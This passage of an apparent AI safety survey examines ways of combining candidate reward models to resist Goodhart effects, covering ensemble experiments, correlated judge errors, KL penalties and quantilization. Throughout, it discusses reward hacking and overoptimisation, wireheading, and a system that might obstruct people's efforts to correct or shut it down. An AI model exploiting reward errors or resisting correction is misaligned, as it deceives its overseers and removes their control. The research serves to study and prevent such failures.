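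SFELLA clearly failed in Sokoban. Its final average of 4.36 is exactly what 19 runs at 40 points and 81 runs at −4 would give, so it probably found the reversible route in only about a fifth of the runs. When the researchers multiplied the alignment penalty by ten, the average rose to 40. SEBA's averages during learning were slightly below the plain sum's in all four gridworlds. SEBA assumes that alignment scores are never positive, but these gridworlds gave positive scores for undoing damage.

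The researchers also multiplied each objective by factors from 0.01 to 100. They had expected SFELLA to handle this better than the thresholded method, but the results were mixed. With a hundredfold alignment penalty in UnbreakableBottles, SFELLA's final score fell from 43.64 to 39.37 and the thresholded method's fell to 37.80, while the plain sum still reached 43.62. The extra caution was unnecessary there because the agent could pick up the bottles. With an alignment penalty a hundredth of the original size, no method found the reversible route in Sokoban.

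In another test, they rounded SFELLA's inputs to make it less smooth. In BreakableBottles, its average during learning fell from about 6.5 to 4.08 when they rounded the alignment estimates to whole numbers, and to 1.39 when they rounded them to multiples of 100. This supports their explanation that SFELLA learned quickly because it responded to small changes in both objectives.

Where the transform is applied also matters. In these experiments, the agent transformed its estimates of the total reward that would follow each action. In an earlier version of the work, Smith and colleagues also transformed each reward as it arrived. SFELLA then lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded method in Doors. The Doors result may be because the formulas then give ln 2, or 0.69, for closing the doors but subtract 1.72 for each of the two extra moves it takes.

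A final experiment compared SFELLA with MORE, an earlier function that ranks actions exactly as ELA does. The agent had to balance food and drink, and could also collect gold by giving up some of both. When gold was worth 1.6 a turn, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 turns collecting it, compared with 40 for MORE, and got slightly less food and drink. MORE visited the gold most often when it was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often at higher values. An upper limit on what each objective can contribute protects against one candidate's exaggerated scores, but it also makes the system ignore large, real gains.

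The experiments used very small worlds with two or three objectives, and Smith and colleagues say they did not directly test whether using several objectives reduces Goodhart effects. The experiments are better evidence about how caution affects learning.

A later paper, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), found another case where the transform makes no difference. It trained language models with a plain average, a minimum and the log-sigmoid transform. When there are two rewards, each 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, the paper's log-sigmoid total is −4.25 if an answer passes neither test, −2.25 if it passes one, and −0.25 if it passes both. These totals are equally spaced, so after standardisation the training signal is the same as for the average. With equal weights, the soft minimum also ranks answers by how many tests they pass, at any temperature. Only the strict minimum treats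 passing one test as no better than passing none.

Objectives can also be homeostatic, meaning that too much is as bad as too little, as with body temperature. This limits how far a system has reason to push any one measure, but the system still has an incentive to tamper with the measure itself. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies this tampering, known as wireheading, for bounded homeostatic rewards.

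### The cost of permanent caution

A system that stays cautious forever may do little harm but still fail to achieve most of what it could. Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment on Armstrong's post about the robot and the vases. He argued that a system that never resolves its uncertainty will keep spending resources on values that people might have had but don't, at an "astronomically high opportunity cost".

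Armstrong accepts that the uncertainty will never fully go away. He prefers to call it fuzziness, because even complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains would not resolve it. He would accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising a single wrong candidate reward, especially since he thinks extra resources bring diminishing returns. Even without them, he thinks the loss is acceptable if Goodhart effects are likely enough.

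How good this answer is depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose ten candidates each reward a different use of resources, only one of them is right, and the system divides its resources equally among the ten uses. If value is proportional to resources, the split loses 90 per cent of the possible value. Backing one candidate would be better on average if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of being right, assuming that a wrong choice is worth nothing. But if value equals the base-10 logarithm of resources and there are 10²² units to divide, the split reduces value only from 22 to 21. Backing one candidate would then be better only if it had more than about a 95 per cent chance of being right. The case for hedging is also stronger if wrong choices are worse than nothing.

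Dai had a second objection, which diminishing returns don't answer. He expected such a system to obstruct people who were trying to work out their values, because they might then want to shut it down or change its goals. People would need a way to correct the system, and its safety would depend mostly on that. Armstrong replied that he was pursuing other approaches to finding people's actual values, and that designers could choose between them later.

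Whether a minimum creates this incentive depends on what the candidates represent. Suppose there are ten. If they are rival hypotheses, a plan to find the right one and then give it everything scores the full value under each, because the inquiry would pick whichever hypothesis is true. An equal split would score only a tenth. If the candidates are instead permanent parts of a fuzzy goal, then once people settle on one, the other nine get nothing. The plan's lowest score is then zero, so the system has a reason to prevent the inquiry. Armstrong's description of fuzziness is closer to the second case, which makes Dai's objection harder to dismiss.

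### Starting cautious and relaxing

Armstrong's post about the conveyor belt proposes caution in stages. He criticises existing methods for limiting side effects as too "syntactic", because they use a formula to keep the world close to a baseline regardless of which changes matter. An agent following such a formula might rescue the vase from the belt and then put it back to cancel out its own effect.

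He proposes instead that the agent learn from what usually happens. For example, people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely leave precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. The project would create many small worlds, some with the agent and others with simulated humans or other artificial agents, in which life goes on acceptably if nobody interferes. The agent would then carry out tasks such as cleaning or transport while preserving the typical features of these worlds and the relations between them.

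Armstrong expects the first stage to produce an agent that is "far too conservative". His example is an AI surgeon that learns from human operations. Patients who survive usually have some pain afterwards, so a surgeon that preserved every typical feature might hurt patients to keep their pain at the usual level. The second stage relaxes the caution while keeping as much protection against side effects as possible. For example, people could tell the surgeon that it may reduce pain even though pain usually follows a successful operation.

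Each preserved feature can block an action, just as a candidate reward can, so each permission to ignore a feature makes the agent less likely to stop acting. If 50 features each independently block a good action 5 per cent of the time, and people identify 40 of them as incidental, the chance that nothing blocks the action rises from 0.08 to 0.60. This seems better than raising the temperature, which makes every feature and candidate less able to block an action, including the ones that matter. People might still give permission to ignore a feature whose importance they don't understand.

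The proposal describes no experiments. It also makes the first stage easier by programming the features in advance, and leaves less explicit features to later projects. One commenter pointed out that the proposal resembles earlier work on inferring preferences from how people have already arranged their surroundings, and Armstrong agreed that this work was very relevant.

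## What experiments with several reward models show

The calculations so far have assumed a degree of independence between the candidates' errors. With trained reward models, researchers can measure it, and can also check whether a cautious rule improves a language model's answers.

### A stronger model as the judge

To test a rule, researchers need a measure of true utility, and having people rate every answer is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair, and smaller reward models learn from those labels. Researchers then optimise a language model, called the policy, against the smaller models and score the results with the gold model. If the smaller models' scores keep rising while the gold score falls, the policy has begun to exploit errors in the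 smaller models, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The experiments usually optimise the policy's answers in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, the usual measure of optimisation pressure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. PPO training often reduces the reward by a penalty proportional to this divergence.

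The gold model is also a proxy. Because it supplies the labels, the experiment treats its scores as correct. If it overrates long answers, a small reward model that learns to overrate them too will be counted as accurate. The experiment can therefore reveal only the small models' mistakes in imitating the gold model, not the gold model's own mistakes.

### Five copies of one reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this design with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. They replaced the single small reward model with an ensemble of five, each with 44 million parameters in most experiments. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Because human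 raters often disagree, the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the pairs in some experiments.

They compared the average of the five scores, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. The last rule is closely related to the soft minimum, which at a high temperature T is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2T. The penalty that worked best with best-of-n sampling, λ = 0.5, therefore corresponds to T = 1. The two rules agree only when the scores are close together relative to T. For scores of (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), the average is 2 and the variance is 16, so the penalised average is −6, lower than any of the five scores. The soft minimum at T = 1 is 0.22.

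In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the penalised average led to overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation with those wrong labels. All three rules still reached higher final gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and up to about 75 per cent with wrong ones.

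Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised average reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model and wrong labels, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO training. With wrong labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the average, but only about 20 per cent when it maximised the penalised average with λ = 0.1. This supports the idea that a policy trained on the average learns to give answers that one model overrates. Adding a fourth model improved the results noticeably, while adding a fifth made little difference. The benefits also held for reward models of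 1.3 billion parameters and for different amounts of training data.

These are the most favourable results for cautious aggregation, but random mislabelling is an easy error for an ensemble to handle because it doesn't push the scores in any consistent direction. The five models learned from the same wrong labels, yet from the start their scores differed from one another much more than with correct labels. Much of the noise therefore became disagreement, which the cautious rules penalise. If raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, all five models would probably learn the same bias, and there would be little disagreement to penalise.

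An ensemble of this kind can take little extra compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three full reward models with a single network that had three separate output layers. Policies trained with PPO on either ensemble reached similar gold scores, while a policy trained on one ordinary reward model overoptimised. This may be because full models with the same pretraining differ so little that separate output layers capture most of the difference. But *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another way of merging reward models, cites a comparison in which ensembles of separate output layers did worse against reward hacking than ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout a network.

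### Different pretraining, and flaws that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether more varied training makes an ensemble safer. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

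The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without introducing false claims. The first two used preferences from human raters instead of a gold model. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because it might share the smaller models' errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2 Large, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare the answers.

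On held-out data like the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest agreed with the raters on 71.4 per cent of Reddit summaries on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The models differed much more on answers selected for their high scores. When one model chose the best of n answers, models with different pretraining scored its choice significantly lower than it did. Models with the same pretraining also scored it lower, but by less. The gap remained with larger models. On Reddit summaries and helpful replies, two models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

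This supports using several candidate reward models, because models that look interchangeable on familiar data can disagree once optimisation begins. It also suggests that ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues miss much of the possible disagreement, because all their members share the same pretraining.

To use a minimum, Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make scores comparable across reward models. Reward models trained on pairs of answers have arbitrary zero points, which affect the minimum and the median but not how the average ranks answers. They therefore added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls each model's scores towards a common zero.

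The researchers built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed individual reward models, and those that differed in pretraining generalised better. They combined the models' scores using the average, the median, the average minus the standard deviation, or the minimum. The minimum did worse than the other rules.

This need not contradict Coste and colleagues' results. In the earlier calculation, the average did better than the minimum with normal errors, and the minimum had a large advantage only with thick-tailed ones. With the Pareto errors from that calculation, a search through 12,500 answers would give a corresponding error of about 50 for the average of five models and 2.6 for their minimum. If reward models had such errors, the average should have failed badly in Coste and colleagues' largest searches, even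 with correct labels. It did not, which is some evidence that thick-tailed independent errors were not the main problem at that level of search.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found several flaws that no ensemble removed:

- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.
- Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.
- Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

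In one example, a reward model in an ensemble scored an off-topic reply highly, and the ensemble reduced that model's influence. In another, every model gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the user. This is a small, real counterpart of action J, because a rule for combining positive scores can produce a negative one only if it penalises disagreement, and here the models agreed that the reply was good.

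The flaws in the summaries also plausibly result from what the training data reward. A very short summary contains few claims that could be false, so a reward model that checks only factual consistency is unlikely to penalise it, whatever the model's random seed. An ensemble that included a reward model for completeness might do better, but that model would need different training data or a different definition of the task.

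### How many independent judges a panel contains

Afrin and Shihab measured how much judges' errors overlap. If n judges have equally large errors, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.65, eight judges are worth only 1.44 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.54.

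The first check of the theory was a simulation of 120 configurations, each with 50,000 prompts. The configurations combined panels of one, two, four or eight judges, searches of 2 to 32 answers, and six correlations from 0 to 0.9. The largest error among the answers averaged at most 79 per cent of the theoretical limit, and the loss from choosing the wrong answer was at most 12 per cent of its own limit. Because the simulated errors followed the normal distribution that the theory allows, these results mainly confirm the calculations and the code, and provide little evidence about the errors of real judges.

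The audit with real judges used five reward models: three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models, SmolLM2 and a Qwen model, generated 32 answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model from the Llama family served as the standard of quality. The table gives results on 200 test prompts, with SmolLM2 first and Qwen second. Overstatement is how far the panel overrated the answer it chose, and shortfall is how much worse that answer was than the best one available. Both are in standardised score units.

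| Panel | Effective number of judges | Overstatement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DeBERTa judge | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.19 / 1.27 | 1.80 / 1.72 |
| Four judges from three families | 1.56 / 1.49 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 1.62 / 1.45 |

The four judges were equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges, which corresponds to an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56. They reduced the overstatement in the winning score by 33 and 46 per cent, but reduced the shortfall in the winner's quality by only 10 and 16 per cent. An ensemble can therefore make the winning score much more realistic without making the winner much better.

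The true effective number may be higher, because the Llama judge's mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. The audit also can't show whether judges from different families are more independent than judges from the same family, because both of its two-judge panels contained only DeBERTa models. Afrin and Shihab withdrew an earlier finding on this point.

Other studies they review also find strong dependence between models. Kim and colleagues (2025) found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, and a difference in provider or architecture did not guarantee independent errors. Kohli (2026) estimated that nine leading models from seven families, used as judges, gave only about as much information as two independent votes, which is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.44.

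The minimum fails badly only when every judge overrates the same answer. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Chen (2026) that pairwise correlations can't identify the probability that all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If the third is wrong whenever exactly one of the other two is wrong, and right otherwise, all three are never wrong together. If the third is instead right in those cases and wrong otherwise, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases.

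### The minimum against the average on maths problems

Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on maths problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. SmolLM2 wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the same five judges scored them. The researchers tested every possible panel of one to five judges. They used some problems to set the weights and penalties and kept 120 for the final test. For 44 of these 120 problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, so a perfect judge would have chosen 44 correct answers.

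| Rule, for all five judges | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to model the judges' shared biases | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Average weighted by the covariance of the errors | 13 |

The minimum chose the correct answer on one more problem than the average did, a difference well within chance. None of the rules differed reliably from the average. Using more judges had a clearer effect. Panels of five chose correct answers about 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8).

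The average did better than the minimum on another measure, how far the panel overrated its chosen answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. Only the covariance-weighted rule did as well as the average. The minimum's weaker result fits the earlier calculation for normal errors, in which the minimum produced lower scores overall but larger errors relative to a typical action.

Only about 3 per cent of SmolLM2's answers were correct, so a few problems could change how the rules rank. The audit also covers only one small model and one kind of task. Still, its results make a large practical advantage for the minimum unlikely in searches of this size.

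### When disagreement gives a warning

In the PPO experiments, checking whether the reward models disagreed helped to some extent in detecting exploitation. Disagreement grew while Coste and colleagues' policy maximised the average of the models' rewards, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rank correlation between reward models fell as training moved the policy further from its starting point.

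But disagreement between judges can also fall as their average becomes less reliable. For four judges whose errors each have a variance of 1, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 cuts the expected disagreement from 0.75 to 0.075 but raises the variance of the average's error from 0.25 to 0.925.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't identify shared error, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often real judges agree on a bad answer. They chose not to compare this rate across panels of different sizes because they hadn't set the thresholds in advance and no longer had the necessary records. Eisenstein and colleagues' examples are better evidence that shared error occurs in practice, though they don't show how common it is.

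Disagreement might still help designers decide where to collect more data. In a small trial, Afrin and Shihab trained one set of models on prompts where the judges disagreed most and another on random prompts. Across three pairs of training runs, a separate judge scored the first set higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95 per cent interval for the mean difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the trial was too small to show whether the method works. They cite Gleave and Irving (2022), in which choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. The uncertainty estimates in that study were only weakly related to the reward models' errors.

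### Caution against every nearby reward

Random seeds give designers little control over which errors an ensemble covers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the candidates as every reward function close enough to a given proxy. The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

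In such a problem, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later turns counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. Karwowski and colleagues treat the list of frequencies as a point in space. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in its direction without leaving the solid.

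Suppose the proxy and the true reward point in directions 60 degrees apart. A policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along that face. If it turns by 20 degrees, its new direction is at most 80 degrees from the true reward's, so the true reward still rises. If it turns by 40 degrees, the angle could be as large as 100 degrees, and the true reward could fall.

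More optimisation means more turns, and the direction of the steepest path moves steadily further from the proxy's. This explains why a proxy can be useful at first and harmful later, even though neither reward function has changed, and why proxies closer to the true reward are safer.

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and φ the angle by which the path has turned away from the proxy's direction. If the proxy's vector has length 1, each unit of distance along the path raises the proxy by cos φ. The true reward could fall once θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. So the system should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. On the steepest path, stopping there gives the highest minimum over all rewards within angle θ of the proxy.

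Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for finding the best worst case among all policies, including those off this path. It applies the minimum rule to infinitely many candidates, which they put on a common scale by giving every reward vector the same length. Let a be how far a policy's point lies in the proxy's direction, and b how far it lies to the side. For a proxy of length 1, the system maximises

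a − b tan θ

For example, one policy might have a = 10 and b = 8, and another a = 8 and b = 2. The first scores higher on the proxy alone. If the true reward could be 30 degrees away from the proxy, the worst-case scores are 5.4 and 6.8, so the system chooses the second. If it could be only 10 degrees away, the scores are 8.6 and 7.6, so the system chooses the first.

Their main experiments tested the stopping rule, not this objective. They generated gridworlds, trees and random decision problems with up to 512 states, then mixed pairs of random rewards to create proxies at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss tended to be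 smaller when θ was small.

The system misses possible gains because a fall in just one of the possible rewards can stop it. The same problem can prevent the minimum rule from making any change at all. Just past the stopping point, further optimisation would almost always reduce only one of the possible rewards, while most of the others would still rise. The system stops anyway because that one might be the true reward.

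The protection also depends on knowing θ. In the experiments, the researchers could calculate it because they had created both the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designers think, the system may do as badly as one that maximises the proxy alone. Assuming that the true reward lies within θ of the proxy is a geometric form of the realizability assumption. Designers might estimate θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but an estimate based on familiar situations could be too low for unfamiliar ones.

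### Copies are not rival candidates

Experiments with ensembles of reward models test a weaker version of Armstrong's original proposal. His candidates are different answers to a question that the data leave open, such as whether "happy" refers to the expression or the caption, whereas the models in an ensemble are all trained to learn the same thing from the same preferences. If reading the caption is easier than recognising a smile, five networks with different random seeds may all learn to read the caption, and taking the minimum of their scores would offer no protection.

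Different pretraining helps, but only by chance, because nothing in Eisenstein and colleagues' training encouraged the reward models to find different explanations of the data. A closer test would deliberately generate reward models that disagree, as in the HappyFaces test, and then optimise a policy against their minimum, soft minimum and average. Neither the minimum's poor results on ordinary ensembles nor Coste and colleagues' good results show whether it would succeed in that test.

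The searches were also small. Eisenstein and colleagues compared at most 64 answers per prompt, and Afrin and Shihab at most 32. Coste and colleagues searched through 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At the same rate, a million answers per prompt would take about 56,000 hours. PPO can move a policy much further from its starting point, but the policies in these experiments were small language models that could do little more than write bad answers. They could not find elaborate plans that every reward model would mistake for excellent ones.

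Finally, the reward-model experiments mostly measured average quality, but much of the case for the minimum is about preventing rare disasters. A rule that gives slightly worse answers on average could still be worth using if it prevented one catastrophic action in a million. These experiments could not detect such a benefit, because the worst outcome was usually a poor summary or an unhelpful reply, and a few very bad answers would hardly change the average.

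## Whether the strength of optimisation must be limited as well

If every candidate reward's error were small for every possible action, a system could safely maximise an aggregate of the candidates without limit. Designers can rarely show that the errors are this small, and a strong search tends to end up at actions for which they have the least evidence. Some researchers conclude that designers must limit the search as well as improve the objective.

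Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the problem of mild optimisation. They want a system that achieves its goal fairly well and then stops. A system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might instead use every resource it has to make sure the count is right. A penalty for side effects could fail in a similar way if the system put its effort into hiding its actions from bystanders. Setting a target score instead of asking for the maximum is not enough, because the system may find an extreme way of reaching the target before it finds an ordinary one.

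### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilization replaces the search for the best action with a random draw. The designers choose a trusted distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The system ranks the actions by expected score and draws one from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under γ. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised in its announcement *New paper* (2015).

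The method comes with a bound on harm. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that its score leaves out, which is never negative. An action in the top fraction has its probability raised from γ(a) to γ(a)/q, and every other action has its probability cut to zero. If Q is the resulting distribution, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

With q = 0.01, the expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution.

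Suppose every candidate wrongly rates action J highly, and people would take J once in a million decisions. A system that maximises the average, the minimum or the soft minimum takes J whenever it is available, while a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 decisions. The candidates overrate J by about 28 points, so under the quantilizer J adds at most 0.003 points to the expected hidden harm.

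The bound holds for shared errors because it already allows for the worst case, in which the top fraction contains every harmful action. It therefore holds whether one candidate or all of them put J in that fraction. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

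The bound doesn't protect benefits that the scores leave out. If people's usual actions have such a benefit, the quantilizer may drop all the actions that produce it.

Limiting optimisation also lowers the score. The table is based on the assumptions that scores under γ follow a standard normal distribution and that the average hidden harm under γ is 0.01 in the same units.

| Fraction q | Average score | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed net value |
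|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |
| One in a million | 4.95 | 10,000 | about −9,995 |

The score rises slowly as q falls, while the possible harm grows tenfold with each row from 0.1 to 0.001. In this example, the best guarantee is about 1.9, when q is about 0.03.

According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of protection. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under γ, a strategy gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Best-of-n sampling from γ comes close to this optimum. It makes an action at most n times as likely, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws. The best of 100 draws has an average score of 2.51, compared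 with 2.67 for the 0.01-quantilizer.

The designers still have to choose q without knowing the hidden harm. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose actions like J have the highest scores and a total probability of one in a thousand under γ. As q falls, the average score of the chosen actions keeps rising, while these actions go from 10 per cent of the choices at q = 0.01 to half at q = 0.002 and all of them at q = 0.001.

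Repeated decisions are another weakness of quantilization. If a system quantilizes ten successive steps separately at q = 0.01, a harmful sequence could become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 100. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests doing this without listing every plan, by sampling each step from the quantilized distribution over plans, given the steps already taken.

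A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises. MIRI answers that it will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. That makes the step unlikely, but *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that observes a false reward in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays in it. If 1,000 states reach the threshold and ten of them have false rewards, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of settling in one of those ten. Its average loss over time is close to zero when states with false rewards are rare. However, visiting every state would be unacceptable if a single visit could cause a disaster.

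### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The usual restraint on language models during training is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the model before reward training. The system maximises its average score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. The best policy is π₀ with each action's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1, which shifts probability towards actions with high scores. This mirrors the game behind the soft minimum, in which an adversary moves weight towards candidates with low scores.

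The KL divergence can be small even when a rare action becomes far more likely. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent makes it 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08. A 0.01-quantilizer has a much larger divergence, log 100 (about 4.6), but makes no action more than 100 times as likely.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

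One such policy takes the answers that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to k/t, for some fixed k. These answers add at least about k to the average score, because each scores more than t. As t grows, the policy raises the probabilities of fewer answers, and if the tail is heavy, the divergence shrinks to zero.

With the Pareto errors used earlier, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If the policy raises the total probability of those answers to 1 per cent, the average error rises by about 20, at a divergence of 0.08. The policy can get the same increase from answers with errors above a million by raising their total probability from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The divergence is then only about 0.00015. If the errors were standard normal, a divergence that small could raise the average error by at most 0.017.

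If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy can't have much more true utility than the reference policy, so its huge proxy reward is nearly all error. If harm is heavy-tailed, the same construction gives policies with tiny divergence and enormous expected harm. Quantilization rules this out as long as the expected harm under the trusted distribution is small.

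The theorem concerns which policies exist and doesn't establish which ones training finds. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow during training, which could still lead to high utility. They are more worried about a fixed limit on the divergence, because the policy may then give up ordinary quality to make rare exploits more extreme.

Taking the minimum makes a KL penalty much safer against independent errors, but no safer against a heavy-tailed error that all the rewards share. The average, the minimum and the soft minimum all keep a shared error, and the KL penalty may not stop optimisation from exploiting it. With independent Pareto errors, the minimum of five is still heavy-tailed, so the theorem still applies. But an error of 1,000 or more in the minimum then has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, too rare for any of the searches described here to find.

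Bounding the reward helps. The transformed soft minimum, T(1 − exp(−u/T)), never exceeds T. At T = 1, an answer that scores 1,000 under every candidate reward counts for 1, so the policy can't raise its average much by giving that answer rarely. To raise the average by 0.5 with one-in-a-million answers, it would have to give them about half the time, at a divergence of about 6.2 from the reference policy. The bound must apply to each answer's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a bounded function to the average reward instead leaves near-optimal policies with only the reference policy's level of utility. They also note that bounded rewards are a mistake when true rewards can be enormous, as in share trading.

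### Light tails do not settle the matter

The same paper also proves a more encouraging theorem. If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. A more powerful search might find worse cases.

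The assumption that the error is independent of true utility is the less secure one. Suppose true utility is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for answers with utility between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to answers in that range with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings the expected utility back to zero. The paper suggests that a similar dependence explains why trained models become worse even when their rewards look light-tailed.

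Heavy-tailed errors also undo quantilization's gains. Another theorem in the paper covers systems that, like a quantilizer, choose at random among actions with a proxy score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. For example, if true utility is standard normal and the error is Pareto with exponent 2, the top 1 per cent of actions by proxy score have an average true utility of about 0.2, and the top one in a million about 0.002. With standard normal errors, those averages would be 1.9 and 3.5. Lowering q when errors are heavy-tailed therefore increases the risk and reduces the benefit.

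### How quality changes with search

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this pattern in 2022, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in gold score closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

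Here α measures the initial gain and β measures how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the divergence, the gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

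The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

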